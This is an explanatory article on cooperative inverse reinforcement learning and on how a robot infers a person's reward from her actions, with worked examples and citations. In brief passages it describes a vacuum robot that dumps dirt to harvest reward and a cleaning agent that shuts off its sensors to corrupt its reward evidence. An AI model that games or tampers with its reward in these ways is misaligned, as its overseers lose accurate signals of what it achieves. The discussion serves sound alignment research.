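# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: how human actions inform a reward predictor about future trajectories

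## Rewards, trajectories and the CIRL game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it does not know. The model is a game between a human and a robot, also called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what people value and not a faulty statement of it.

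In such a game, a robot can learn about future events from a human action, as well as about the moment in which the action happens. Someone who fills a kettle, for example, has chosen a course of events that ends with tea over the other courses available. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, counted this as a strength of CIRL when they compared it with other ways of learning what people want. They used the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring it the most reward.

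### States, trajectories and utility

For a robot vacuuming a small flat, the *state* is everything that matters to the task at one moment: the robot's position, the location of the dirt and the battery level. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving, sucking up dirt, emptying its bag or waiting. A *transition* takes the flat from one state to the next. Chance may affect the outcome, so the transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Researchers usually assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Adding rewards makes this a Markov decision process (MDP). If the robot has only partial sensor readings, the process is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions.

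A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. It may be a record of this morning's cleaning, or a course of events that the robot computes and never carries out. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *utility* of a trajectory is the total reward along it. Most work discounts that total. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value:

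U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting gives early rewards more weight than late ones, and when γ is below 1 it keeps the sum finite even if the trajectory never ends. Because chance affects what happens, a policy can lead to many different trajectories. A policy's expected utility is called its *value*, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest value.

Suppose the flat has one patch of dirt, γ is 0.9, and the designer gives a reward of 1 each time the robot sucks up dirt. A robot that cleans the patch and then rests collects 1. A robot that cleans the patch, empties its bag onto the floor, cleans again and repeats this for ever collects more, 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as a case of a reward function that looks reasonable and is wrong. Changing only the reward function can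 reverse the order. If the designer instead gives 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, the resting robot collects 10 and the dumping robot still collects about 5.3.

### When nobody can write the reward down

That repair was easy because the task was small. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner, but answering emails or running a business has no such built-in measure. The goal exists only in the user's intentions, which users often understand only implicitly. Everitt and Hutter give two further reasons to doubt that more careful wording would be enough. The first is that human values are numerous and specific, so a list that omits one of them can favour a future that most people would find repulsive. The second is Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being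 a good measure once it becomes a target, and the dumping robot is a small example of this.

The alternative is to learn the reward from people. A *reward predictor* is a module that takes data from a human and outputs rewards for an agent to maximise. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the human observes what is happening and supplies a piece of data at each step. The data train the predictor, which then converts the agent's latest observation into a reward. In the simplest case, the human supplies the rewards directly and the predictor passes them on. If the human supplies demonstrations or statements of preference instead, the predictor has to interpret them first. It can also score a whole trajectory, including one that the agent has only simulated. Leike and colleagues call the same component a reward model and describe the design as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

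The separation has practical merits. The human does not have to judge every step the agent takes, which matters because an agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Engineers can swap in a more capable agent when one becomes available. The agent, not the human, has to work out which earlier actions led to a good result. Leike and colleagues base much of this on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may collect more reward by outsmarting the predictor than by doing what the human wants.

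### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it.

Suppose a resident of the flat cares about a clean floor and about quiet. At each step she receives a reward of θ if the floor is clean, plus 1 − θ if the flat is quiet. The unknown number θ, between 0 and 1, is the *reward parameter*, which determines her reward function. She is vacuuming by hand, with five steps of work left, when she switches the machine off for good. Finishing would have given her no reward for five noisy, dirty steps and then a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is a utility of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. Stopping gives her 1 − θ on every step, a utility of 10(1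 − θ). If those were her only options and she took the better one, θ can be at most about 0.41. An observer can therefore rule out more than half the range of θ by comparing the future she chose with the one she gave up.

Inferring the reward from the human's actions depends heavily on the assumption that the human chose perfectly. Much of the later work replaces this assumption with a formula in which better options are more probable. Even perfect choices would not be enough to identify the reward function. As Leike and colleagues note, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all options equally good.

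Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also question whether IRL produces a helpful robot even when it works, and they find two flaws. The obvious one is that a robot which learns the human's reward function and then acts on it has adopted that function as its own. If it learned from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. The simple fix is to set the robot's objective permanently to maximizing the human's reward, so that learning about the person's desire for coffee makes the robot better at serving them.

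The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person it observes is doing the task efficiently, but simply making coffee while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. The robot might ask what a button is for, or try making a pot itself, even if its first attempts failed. These activities don't fit IRL's assumption because they aren't optimal ways to make coffee. Leike and colleagues note that asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days in a row so that a machine can work out the pattern.

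### The game and its order of play

CIRL accounts for teaching by making the human a player. Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, and each part has a counterpart in the flat.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the flat |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the dirt lies, which machines are running |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | she vacuums, stops or reads; it cleans, waits or docks |
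| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how the dirt and the noise change |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for a clean floor plus 1 − θ for quiet |
| P₀ | a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ | how dirty the flat is likely to be, how much residents tend to mind noise |
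| γ | the discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know P₀ and so share the same prior beliefs about θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose an action. They then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each observes the other's action. The transition function then gives the next state, and the process repeats with the same θ.

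Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that both players "receive" the reward, which a newcomer could easily misread. The reward counts towards the robot's score, but the robot never observes it. In their definition, the robot's policy takes in only past states and actions. If the robot did observe the reward in the flat, a single reading on a quiet step with a dirty floor would equal 1 − θ. The robot could then work out θ and stop paying attention to the resident.

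A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together achieve the highest value. The robot can serve the human better once it knows more about θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the objective includes neither teaching nor learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible value of θ. The robot can therefore forget the human's past actions as long as it keeps the resulting belief.

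The definition assumes that the human can observe her own reward function. Leike and colleagues object that people are not usually aware of all their preferences, and that someone who could observe her reward function might just give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. They add that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. They still approve of the model's emphasis on efficient ways for people to communicate what they want.

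CIRL resembles a system with a reward predictor, but human preferences affect the reward differently. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents both as graphs whose arrows show what affects what and what each player can observe. In the reward modelling diagram, the human's preferences shape the feedback data used to train the reward model, which produces the reward, so the preferences affect the reward only through the data. In the CIRL diagram, an arrow runs directly from the reward parameter to every reward. Human actions take the place of feedback, but they change the state of the world and not the reward function. The robot never sees the rewards, so it may still be unsure at the end how much reward it has received. Misreading a human action in CIRL therefore distorts the robot's belief about its target, while bad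 feedback in reward modelling changes the target itself.

To speak of a reward predictor in CIRL at all, as Everitt and Hutter do, takes a small translation. The predictor is the robot's belief about θ, put to work on trajectories:

predicted utility of a trajectory = Σ P(θ | human actions so far) × (utility of the trajectory if θ is the true parameter)

with the sum running over all values of θ. Suppose the robot began with every θ equally likely and then saw the resident switch off the vacuum cleaner. If it takes her to have chosen perfectly, and for her own immediate benefit, its average θ is now about 0.2. It predicts a reward of 0.8 for a quiet step with a dirty floor and 0.2 for a noisy step with a clean one, whether or not the flat has ever been in either condition.

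Everitt and Hutter give a formula of this kind for a design in which the agent and predictor form a single Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah described that design as similar to CIRL when he summarised their report in the Alignment Newsletter.

### The claim about looking ahead

Everitt and Hutter compare three kinds of data that could train a reward predictor. The first is actions, which in CIRL are whatever the human chooses to do in the world she shares with the robot. The second is preference comparisons, in which a human judges one displayed trajectory to be better than another. The third is stories about what people do and how it turns out.

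In CIRL, they argue, a human action is evidence that the trajectory it leads to has higher utility than the alternatives. This evidence is mainly about situations that may arise later, so learning from human actions "naturally allows the reward predictor to look ahead". They write that preferences between past events teach the predictor only about past events, though it can use them to withhold high reward from a situation that looks good until data from other, trusted situations confirm that it is. Stories can describe the utility of past, present and future situations, so they allow general cross-checking.

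The comparison is part of an argument about tampering. Everitt and Hutter worry about agents that corrupt the evidence of how well they are doing, and they recommend "decoupled" data, which carry information about situations other than the present one. They illustrate learning ahead with a cleaning agent that shuts off its cameras and data sensors. The agent then sees no dirt and receives no new human data to correct that impression. If the reward predictor has already learned that such situations have low utility, it will still give them low reward.

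The report that contains this argument won first place in a round of the AI Alignment Prize, and Shah praised how it organised a scattered set of older papers. It is also visibly a draft, since two sentences in the section on decoupled data break off and one passage repeats for more than a page. The remark about looking ahead appears there only as discussion, and no theorem or experiment supports it.

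According to a note on the first page, a later paper supersedes the whole report. In the 2021 version of that paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues class CIRL as "direct learning", in which the agent tries to optimise the intended reward function itself and treats what the user does as information about it. A footnote lists user actions, trajectory preferences and verbal instructions among the forms this information can take. The main text does not repeat or withdraw the comparison of what each form reveals about past and future, so the argument for that comparison is still the few sentences from 2018.

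## What a single human action says about the alternatives

To quantify Everitt and Hutter's claim about human actions, a robot needs a model of how people choose. It can then use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward parameter θ after each action it sees.

### From an action to a belief

The usual choice model makes better actions exponentially more probable:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ))

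Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s for someone whose reward parameter is θ. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The sum cancels in the ratio of two actions' probabilities, leaving exp(β × the difference in value), so only differences in value affect her choice.

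Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to treat an expert's actions as evidence about her reward function. They justified the exponential form on the grounds that it satisfies their assumptions about the expert and is easy to reason with. It has since become the default. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists uses of it in economics, psychology and AI, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the standard model. Notation varies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write λ where this formula has β, but in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, λ divides the value instead of multiplying it, so a λ near 0 means near-perfect choice.

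Once the robot has seen an action, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

P(θ | a, s) = P(a | s, θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) × P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief before the action, and the sum runs over all possible reward parameters θ′. The rule moves probability towards the parameters under which the action was likely. If the robot sees several actions, it multiplies their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows the same policy throughout.

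### A turn at a junction

Suppose a robot watches a woman reach a junction in a corridor. Turning left takes her to a kitchen in three steps, and turning right takes her to a workshop. The robot considers two hypotheses about what she wants. Under hypothesis K, left is worth 2 to her and right is worth 0. Under hypothesis W, the values are reversed. These values are measured from the junction, so they already include discounting along the way. The robot gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, so it expects left and right to be worth 1 each.

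She turns left. With β = 1, the choice model gives that turn a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, if K is true, and 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12, if W is true. Since the two hypotheses were equally likely before the turn, Bayes' rule raises the probability of K to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. The kitchen's expected value rises from 1 to about 1.76 and the workshop's falls from 1 to about 0.24, although nobody has entered either room.

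The size of the change depends on β:

| β | Chance of "left" under K | Chance of "left" under W | Belief in K after "left" | Expected value of the kitchen | Expected value of the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| infinity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When β = 0, her behaviour does not depend on her wishes, so the robot learns nothing from it. When β is infinite, a single turn is enough to tell K from W with certainty. For values in between, each left turn multiplies the odds of K against W by e²ᵝ, which is about 7.4 when β is 1. A right turn on a later visit divides the odds by the same number, cancelling the effect of one left turn.

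The prior matters as much as the action. If the robot had started with only a 5 per cent belief in K, perhaps because it had often seen her carrying tools, one left turn would raise that belief to about 28 per cent. The robot would still expect the workshop to be worth more, 1.44 against 0.56. An action therefore shifts the comparison towards the trajectory the human chose, but the robot need not conclude that this trajectory is better.

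If the robot must act now, without further evidence, it should also average over the hypotheses, as in these figures. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the least expected loss. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so its average value over several reward functions equals its value under their average.

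### Expected value, and what happens later

A single action rarely determines the whole trajectory. The woman may turn left and find the kitchen closed, or she may change course on the way. The choice model therefore compares actions by the expected value of the trajectories that could follow each one. The robot cannot calculate this value from the reward function alone, because the value also depends on how the world behaves and on what both players do afterwards.

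Suppose the workshop is locked three times out of four, the woman knows this, and a wasted walk is worth 0 to her. Under W, turning right is now worth only 0.5, so she would turn left about 38 per cent of the time. Her wishes are the same as before, but a left turn is now weaker evidence and raises the probability of K to only 0.70.

The robot's own plans have a similar effect. If the workshop is open but the robot is already on its way to fetch whatever she might need there, then under W she gets her reward of 2 whichever way she turns, so she turns left half the time. Seeing her turn left then raises the probability of K to about 0.64. In a CIRL game this reasoning is circular, because the robot's plans depend on its belief about θ, which depends on how it interprets her action. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the circularity by assuming that she acts as though no robot were there.

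Researchers also have to make an assumption about how well the human will act later. Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal value, which assumes that she may make a mistake in the present choice but will act perfectly afterward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers this model alongside maximum causal entropy, in which her later choices are noisy too. That model replaces the value of the best later option with a "soft" value, (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of each later option), which is higher when several good options remain. With β = 1, if two equally good doors lead from a point in the corridor into the kitchen, the second door adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the soft value of that point.

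### What the choice leaves open

The figures of 1.76 and 0.24 are calculated from the rewards that the two hypotheses assign to the rooms. The left turn changed only the weight on each hypothesis, so the figures don't measure what the rooms are worth. Suppose a third hypothesis, K+, assigns 102 to left and 100 to right. The difference is again 2, so K+ gives a left turn the same probability as K does. The odds between K and K+ therefore stay at their prior value however often the woman turns left. Her choices show how much better the kitchen is than the workshop, but not how good either room is.

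If every trajectory goes on forever, adding a constant bonus c to the reward at each step adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every option, where γ is the discount factor. The bonus therefore cancels when the human compares the options. If one option ends the episode sooner than another, the bonus doesn't cancel, because it favours the longer one.

The scale of her rewards is hard to infer from her actions. If she always takes the best option, multiplying all her rewards by 10 doesn't change her behaviour. If her choices are noisy, the formula contains only the product of β and the value, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves her choice probabilities unchanged. A designer who fixes β in advance can learn the scale from how often she takes the worse option, but one action provides very little evidence. With β = 1, for example, she turns left with probability 0.88 if left is better by 2,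 and almost 1 if left is better by 20.

A less obvious change, called *potential-based shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the corridor, suppose Φ is 10 at the kitchen doorway, two steps from the junction, and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the woman now receives an extra 9 for stepping into the doorway and loses 10 for stepping out of it. Discounted back to the junction, the gain and the loss are both worth 8.1 (0.9 × 9 and 0.81 × 10), so the trip to the kitchen has the same value as before. The added terms cancel in the same way on any route, except for the Φ of the starting state, which is the same for all options from that state.

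Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that such a change never alters which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling may make the resulting policy worse. In the doorway example, a predictor that has learned the shaped reward and scores only the first two steps of an imagined walk will overrate them by 8.1, and nothing the woman does at the junction could reveal the error.

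Her choice doesn't rank options that were never available. If a wall blocks the way to a garden, her turn towards the kitchen doesn't show whether she would have preferred the garden. Skalse and colleagues show formally that the rewards of transitions that cannot occur in a given environment can change arbitrarily without affecting her expected reward for any action. The robot can infer something about the garden's reward only if its hypotheses link that reward to the rewards of places she could choose between.

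Skalse and colleagues define the ambiguity of a data source as the set of reward functions that fit it equally well, even with unlimited data. Ambiguity is harmless for a task if every reward function in that set leads to the same result. K and K+ are interchangeable for a robot that must go to either the kitchen or the workshop, but not for one that must decide whether to give up a third thing, worth 50, to visit the kitchen.

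### Perfect and noisy choice

Early work on IRL assumed that the human always takes the best option. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the human acts optimally, each action rules out the reward functions under which some alternative would have been better. For example, when a resident switches off her vacuum cleaner, she rules out the reward functions under which leaving it on would have been better.

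Constraints like these usually leave many reward functions, including the one that is zero everywhere, so the researcher needs another rule for choosing among them. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell favor small rewards by subtracting a penalty for the rewards' total size, which tends to make the reward zero in all but a few states. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this preference acts as a prior. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function in the Bayesian model with a prior concentrated around zero.

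Ramachandran and Amir preferred to keep the whole distribution over reward functions. In a four-state environment they describe, a reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour, and picking one explanation would hide the other two. They could not compute the distribution directly, so they sampled from it with an algorithm that moves between neighbouring reward functions and updates the optimal policy as it goes. They tested the method on nearly optimal simulated experts in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. It recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies.

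In the hard version, a left turn on Monday followed by a right turn on Tuesday is impossible under both K and W, so Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero. With noise at β = 1, the two turns cancel out. Noise also makes a long run of left turns strong evidence against the all-zero reward function, under which each turn is now equally likely to go left or right. But noise weakens conclusions that looked firm. A resident with θ = 0.5 would do better to finish vacuuming, yet with β = 1 she would switch off the machine about 29 per cent of the time, so the robot can no longer rule her out.

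Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the noise to whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each path by its features, such as miles on a motorway or the number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which expresses no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. If each action has a deterministic outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

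The two noisy models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, where one first turn leads to a single route and the other to a fork between two. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives the single route one half and the others one quarter each, which they regard as a defect because the routes are equally good. But counting routes also has a drawback. If the left corridor reaches the kitchen by two equally good doors, the path model makes a left turn more likely under both hypotheses, and with β = 1, seeing a left turn raises K to only 0.81. Under the path model, how strongly an action counts as evidence therefore depends on which routes the modeller treats as separate.

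The disagreement is larger when actions have random outcomes. In these cases, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. It weights an action by the average of the exponentials of the possible rewards, whereas the action model uses the exponential of the average reward. If a person can choose between a certain reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0, the action model makes the two choices equally likely, while the approximation makes the gamble almost four times as likely as the certain reward. A robot that used the approximation would therefore treat a cautious person's choices as unlikely.

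Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on real behaviour. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, learned the drivers' preferences from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The path model's predicted routes matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven. The action model reached 77.3 per cent, or 77.7 per cent when the preferences it learned were used only to find the highest-scoring route, and a planner that picked the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent. These results support the idea that behaviour carries information about preferences beyond speed, but the gap between the two noisy models is small. The test also had no independent check on the drivers' preferences, because it measured only how well each model predicted their routes.

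### How rational should the robot expect the human to be?

In their 2016 paper on CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot can learn more by assuming the human chooses imperfectly than by assuming perfect choice, even though a higher β lets it draw stronger conclusions from each action. In their experiments, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot infers θ from the path by maximum-entropy IRL, then acts alone from a random starting point. The measure is *regret*, the value the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ.

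In an experiment that varied the robot's rationality parameter from assuming purely random human behaviour to assuming optimal behaviour, regret was lowest at intermediate settings. The proposed explanation is that both extremes make it harder to tell reward functions apart. If the robot expects random behaviour, it expects the same behaviour for every value of the reward parameter θ. If it expects optimal behaviour, many values of θ lead to the same best path, so a demonstration of that path cannot distinguish between them.

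At the junction, one hypothesis might be that left is better by 2, and another that left is better by only 0.2. If β is infinite, the person turns left every time under both hypotheses, so observing left turns can't distinguish them. At β = 1, ten left turns in a row have a probability of about 28 per cent under the first hypothesis and 0.25 per cent under the second, a ratio of about 110 to 1. At β = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.09 to 1. Moderate noise lets the robot learn the strength of a preference as well as its direction, because people seldom make mistakes that would greatly reduce their reward.

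The human in the experiment was a program that picked paths to teach the robot, so it could adapt to the noise the robot expected. The result supports the claim that, with such a teacher, a robot that allows for error can distinguish more reward functions than one that expects perfection. It does not show that people are moderately rational. For an ordinary person who isn't teaching, the robot also needs a β that describes her. If she chooses with β = 0.25 and the robot assumes 1, it will give K a probability of 88 per cent when 62 per cent is warranted.

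### The premises

Each step from the left turn to the kitchen's expected value of 1.76 uses an assumption about the woman or about what the robot knows:

- She knows what she wants. The choice model computes her values from the true θ, so she has to be acting on that θ and not on a mistaken idea of it.
- She chooses by value. Apart from random error of a known size, nothing else moves her. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an expert who tries things out in order to explore.
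- She sees the facts. The robot works out her values from the way the world actually behaves, and so takes her to know, for example, whether the workshop is locked. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the usual practice of holding the world's transition probabilities fixed while inferring the reward.
- The robot knows her options. The sum in the choice model runs over the actions she could have taken. If something blocks the right-hand corridor, she turns left with certainty under both hypotheses, and the robot's belief in K should stay at one half.

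## When an action misleads the predictor

If any of the four premises behind the robot's interpretation of the left turn is false, the robot may give the turn too much weight as evidence. In some cases, the turn makes the robot confident of the opposite of the truth.

### People who are still learning what they like

Leike and colleagues' objection that people don't know all their preferences applies most clearly to someone who learns what she likes only by trying things. Suppose the woman is new to the building. The kitchen reliably gives her a little of what she wants. The workshop would usually give her more, but on her only visit there it gave her nothing, so she has gone to the kitchen every day since. With β = 1, ten left turns multiply the robot's odds of K against W by almost 500 million, although all ten result from one disappointing visit.

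Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this situation formally in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts the player must learn by pulling them. In the assistive version, the human proposes an arm each round, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees only her proposals, not the payouts. Regret is the reward the two lose by not pulling the best arm every time.

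A robot can easily help a person who already knows the payouts and proposes the best arm more often than any other. It pulls whichever arm she has proposed most often, and the expected total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail with a learner who always proposes the arm with the best average so far. Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits she and the robot may settle permanently on the worse arm. Her mistakes make further mistakes more likely, whereas the choice model assumes each mistake is independent of the others.

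The experiments used simulated humans with five learning strategies, playing 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit. In one test, the robot had to estimate the payouts from five choices. When it wrongly assumed that the human already knew the payouts, its estimates for three of the five strategies were less accurate than the prior it held before seeing her choices. In another test, robots trained on this assumption lowered the human's total reward under four of the five strategies. With one of these robots, a human who picked at random one time in ten, and otherwise chose the best arm so far, lost 3.95 units of reward over the game. A robot trained with the right model of her learning gained her 2.13 units.

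A robot can therefore help a learner if it models her learning. For example, it can pull every arm now and then so she can see its rewards, and otherwise pull the arm she proposes most. If she proposes the arm with the best average reward more often than any other, the pair almost always pull the best arm in the long run. The robot's model of her learning doesn't always have to be exact. The robot trained for the learner in the last example also helped the other three imperfect learners, though several other mismatches did harm. The bandit's state doesn't change, so these results don't cover longer courses of action such as walking to a kitchen.

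The robot can also infer less about future rewards when the human is still learning what rewards the rooms offer. Her choices reflect the rewards she has already received, so the robot may infer from them what she found in the rooms she knows. But if she avoids a room after trying it once, that is poor evidence of what reward she would get there later.

### Reward or rationality?

Even someone who knows her preferences may not act on them well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The robot has to infer both from her behaviour. They show that even if the robot already knows what she would do in every state, every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with some planner, because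 one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

At the junction, a perfect chooser under K turns left because left is better by 2. A perverse person, who always takes the worst option, also turns left if her rewards are K with the sign reversed, so that left is worth −2 and right 0. Only differences in value affect a choice, so the reversed K is equivalent to W. This means a perfect chooser who wants the kitchen behaves identically to a perverse person who wants the workshop.

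In the choice model, a perverse chooser has a negative β. Suppose the robot allows a 5 per cent chance that β is −1 and otherwise takes it to be 1. The first left turn raises its belief in K from 0.5 to 0.84. Later left turns bring the belief close to 0.95 but can't raise it further, because they don't change the 5 per cent chance that she is perverse. A robot that thought the two values of β equally likely would learn nothing about K.

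Suppose the robot allows a 5 per cent chance that she always turns left out of habit, whatever she wants, and otherwise takes β to be 1. Its belief in K rises to 0.93 after three left turns, then falls to 0.86 after ten and 0.59 after thirty. Habit explains a long run of left turns better than noisy choice does, and turns made out of habit are no evidence of what she wants.

Watching her in other buildings can settle some questions that one junction leaves open, such as how she would rank a garden that is walled off here. It can't settle whether she is perversely choosing against her own preferences, because she could do that in every building. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

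Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's actions isn't enough to identify her reward function. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are about as short as possible. One is that she cares about nothing and her planner outputs whatever she does. Another is that she receives a reward of 1 for exactly the actions she takes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite either. This holds for any programming language in which such operations are short.

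They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence of how intricate human biases are. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details.

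People nevertheless routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. Modest assumptions may help. For instance, a robot that assumes β is positive can rule out the perverse chooser. CIRL makes a stronger assumption by defining the human as a player who tries to maximise her reward. The impossibility result therefore doesn't contradict CIRL, but it means that a robot can't check this assumption by watching more behaviour.

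Other kinds of data can also help distinguish between two explanations of the same action. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, but knowing how she estimated her chances would distinguish them. If Alice were human, an observer would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

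### The closed kitchen

Suppose the kitchen closed an hour ago and the woman at the junction hasn't heard. The robot knows it is closed and assumes that she does too. It is trying to infer whether she wants the kitchen or the printer next to it, either of which would be worth 2 to her. If she wanted the closed kitchen, turning left would gain her nothing, so the robot would expect a left turn only half the time. If she wanted the printer, it would expect one 88 per cent of the time. She turns left, and the robot's belief that she wants the printer rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If the robot had used her beliefs about the kitchen instead of its own, the turn would not have changed its estimate.

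A mistake about direction misleads the robot more. If she wants the kitchen but thinks it is on the right, she will probably turn right, and a robot choosing between K and W will give the workshop a probability of 0.88. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that someone operating a robot arm with unfamiliar controls may steer it badly, and the robot may infer the wrong goal. They cite Reddy and others (2018), who improved the inferred reward by also learning what people believed their actions would do.

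The original CIRL game leaves no room for such mistakes, since both players see the full state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a version in which each player receives only partial observations and the human bases her actions on what she has seen and done so far. They prove that she can form calibrated beliefs about the world if she knows the rules of the game and either knows the assistant's policy or has a calibrated prior over its possible policies. Calibrated means that events she considers 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time.

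If her beliefs are calibrated, she may be uncertain but isn't systematically wrong. The robot can then replace the true value of each turn with the value she would expect from what she has seen. If it doesn't know what she has seen, it must average over the possibilities. However, the theorem assumes she knows the robot's policy, and few users of an assistant know its policy. The result also doesn't cover someone who is mistaken about how the building works.

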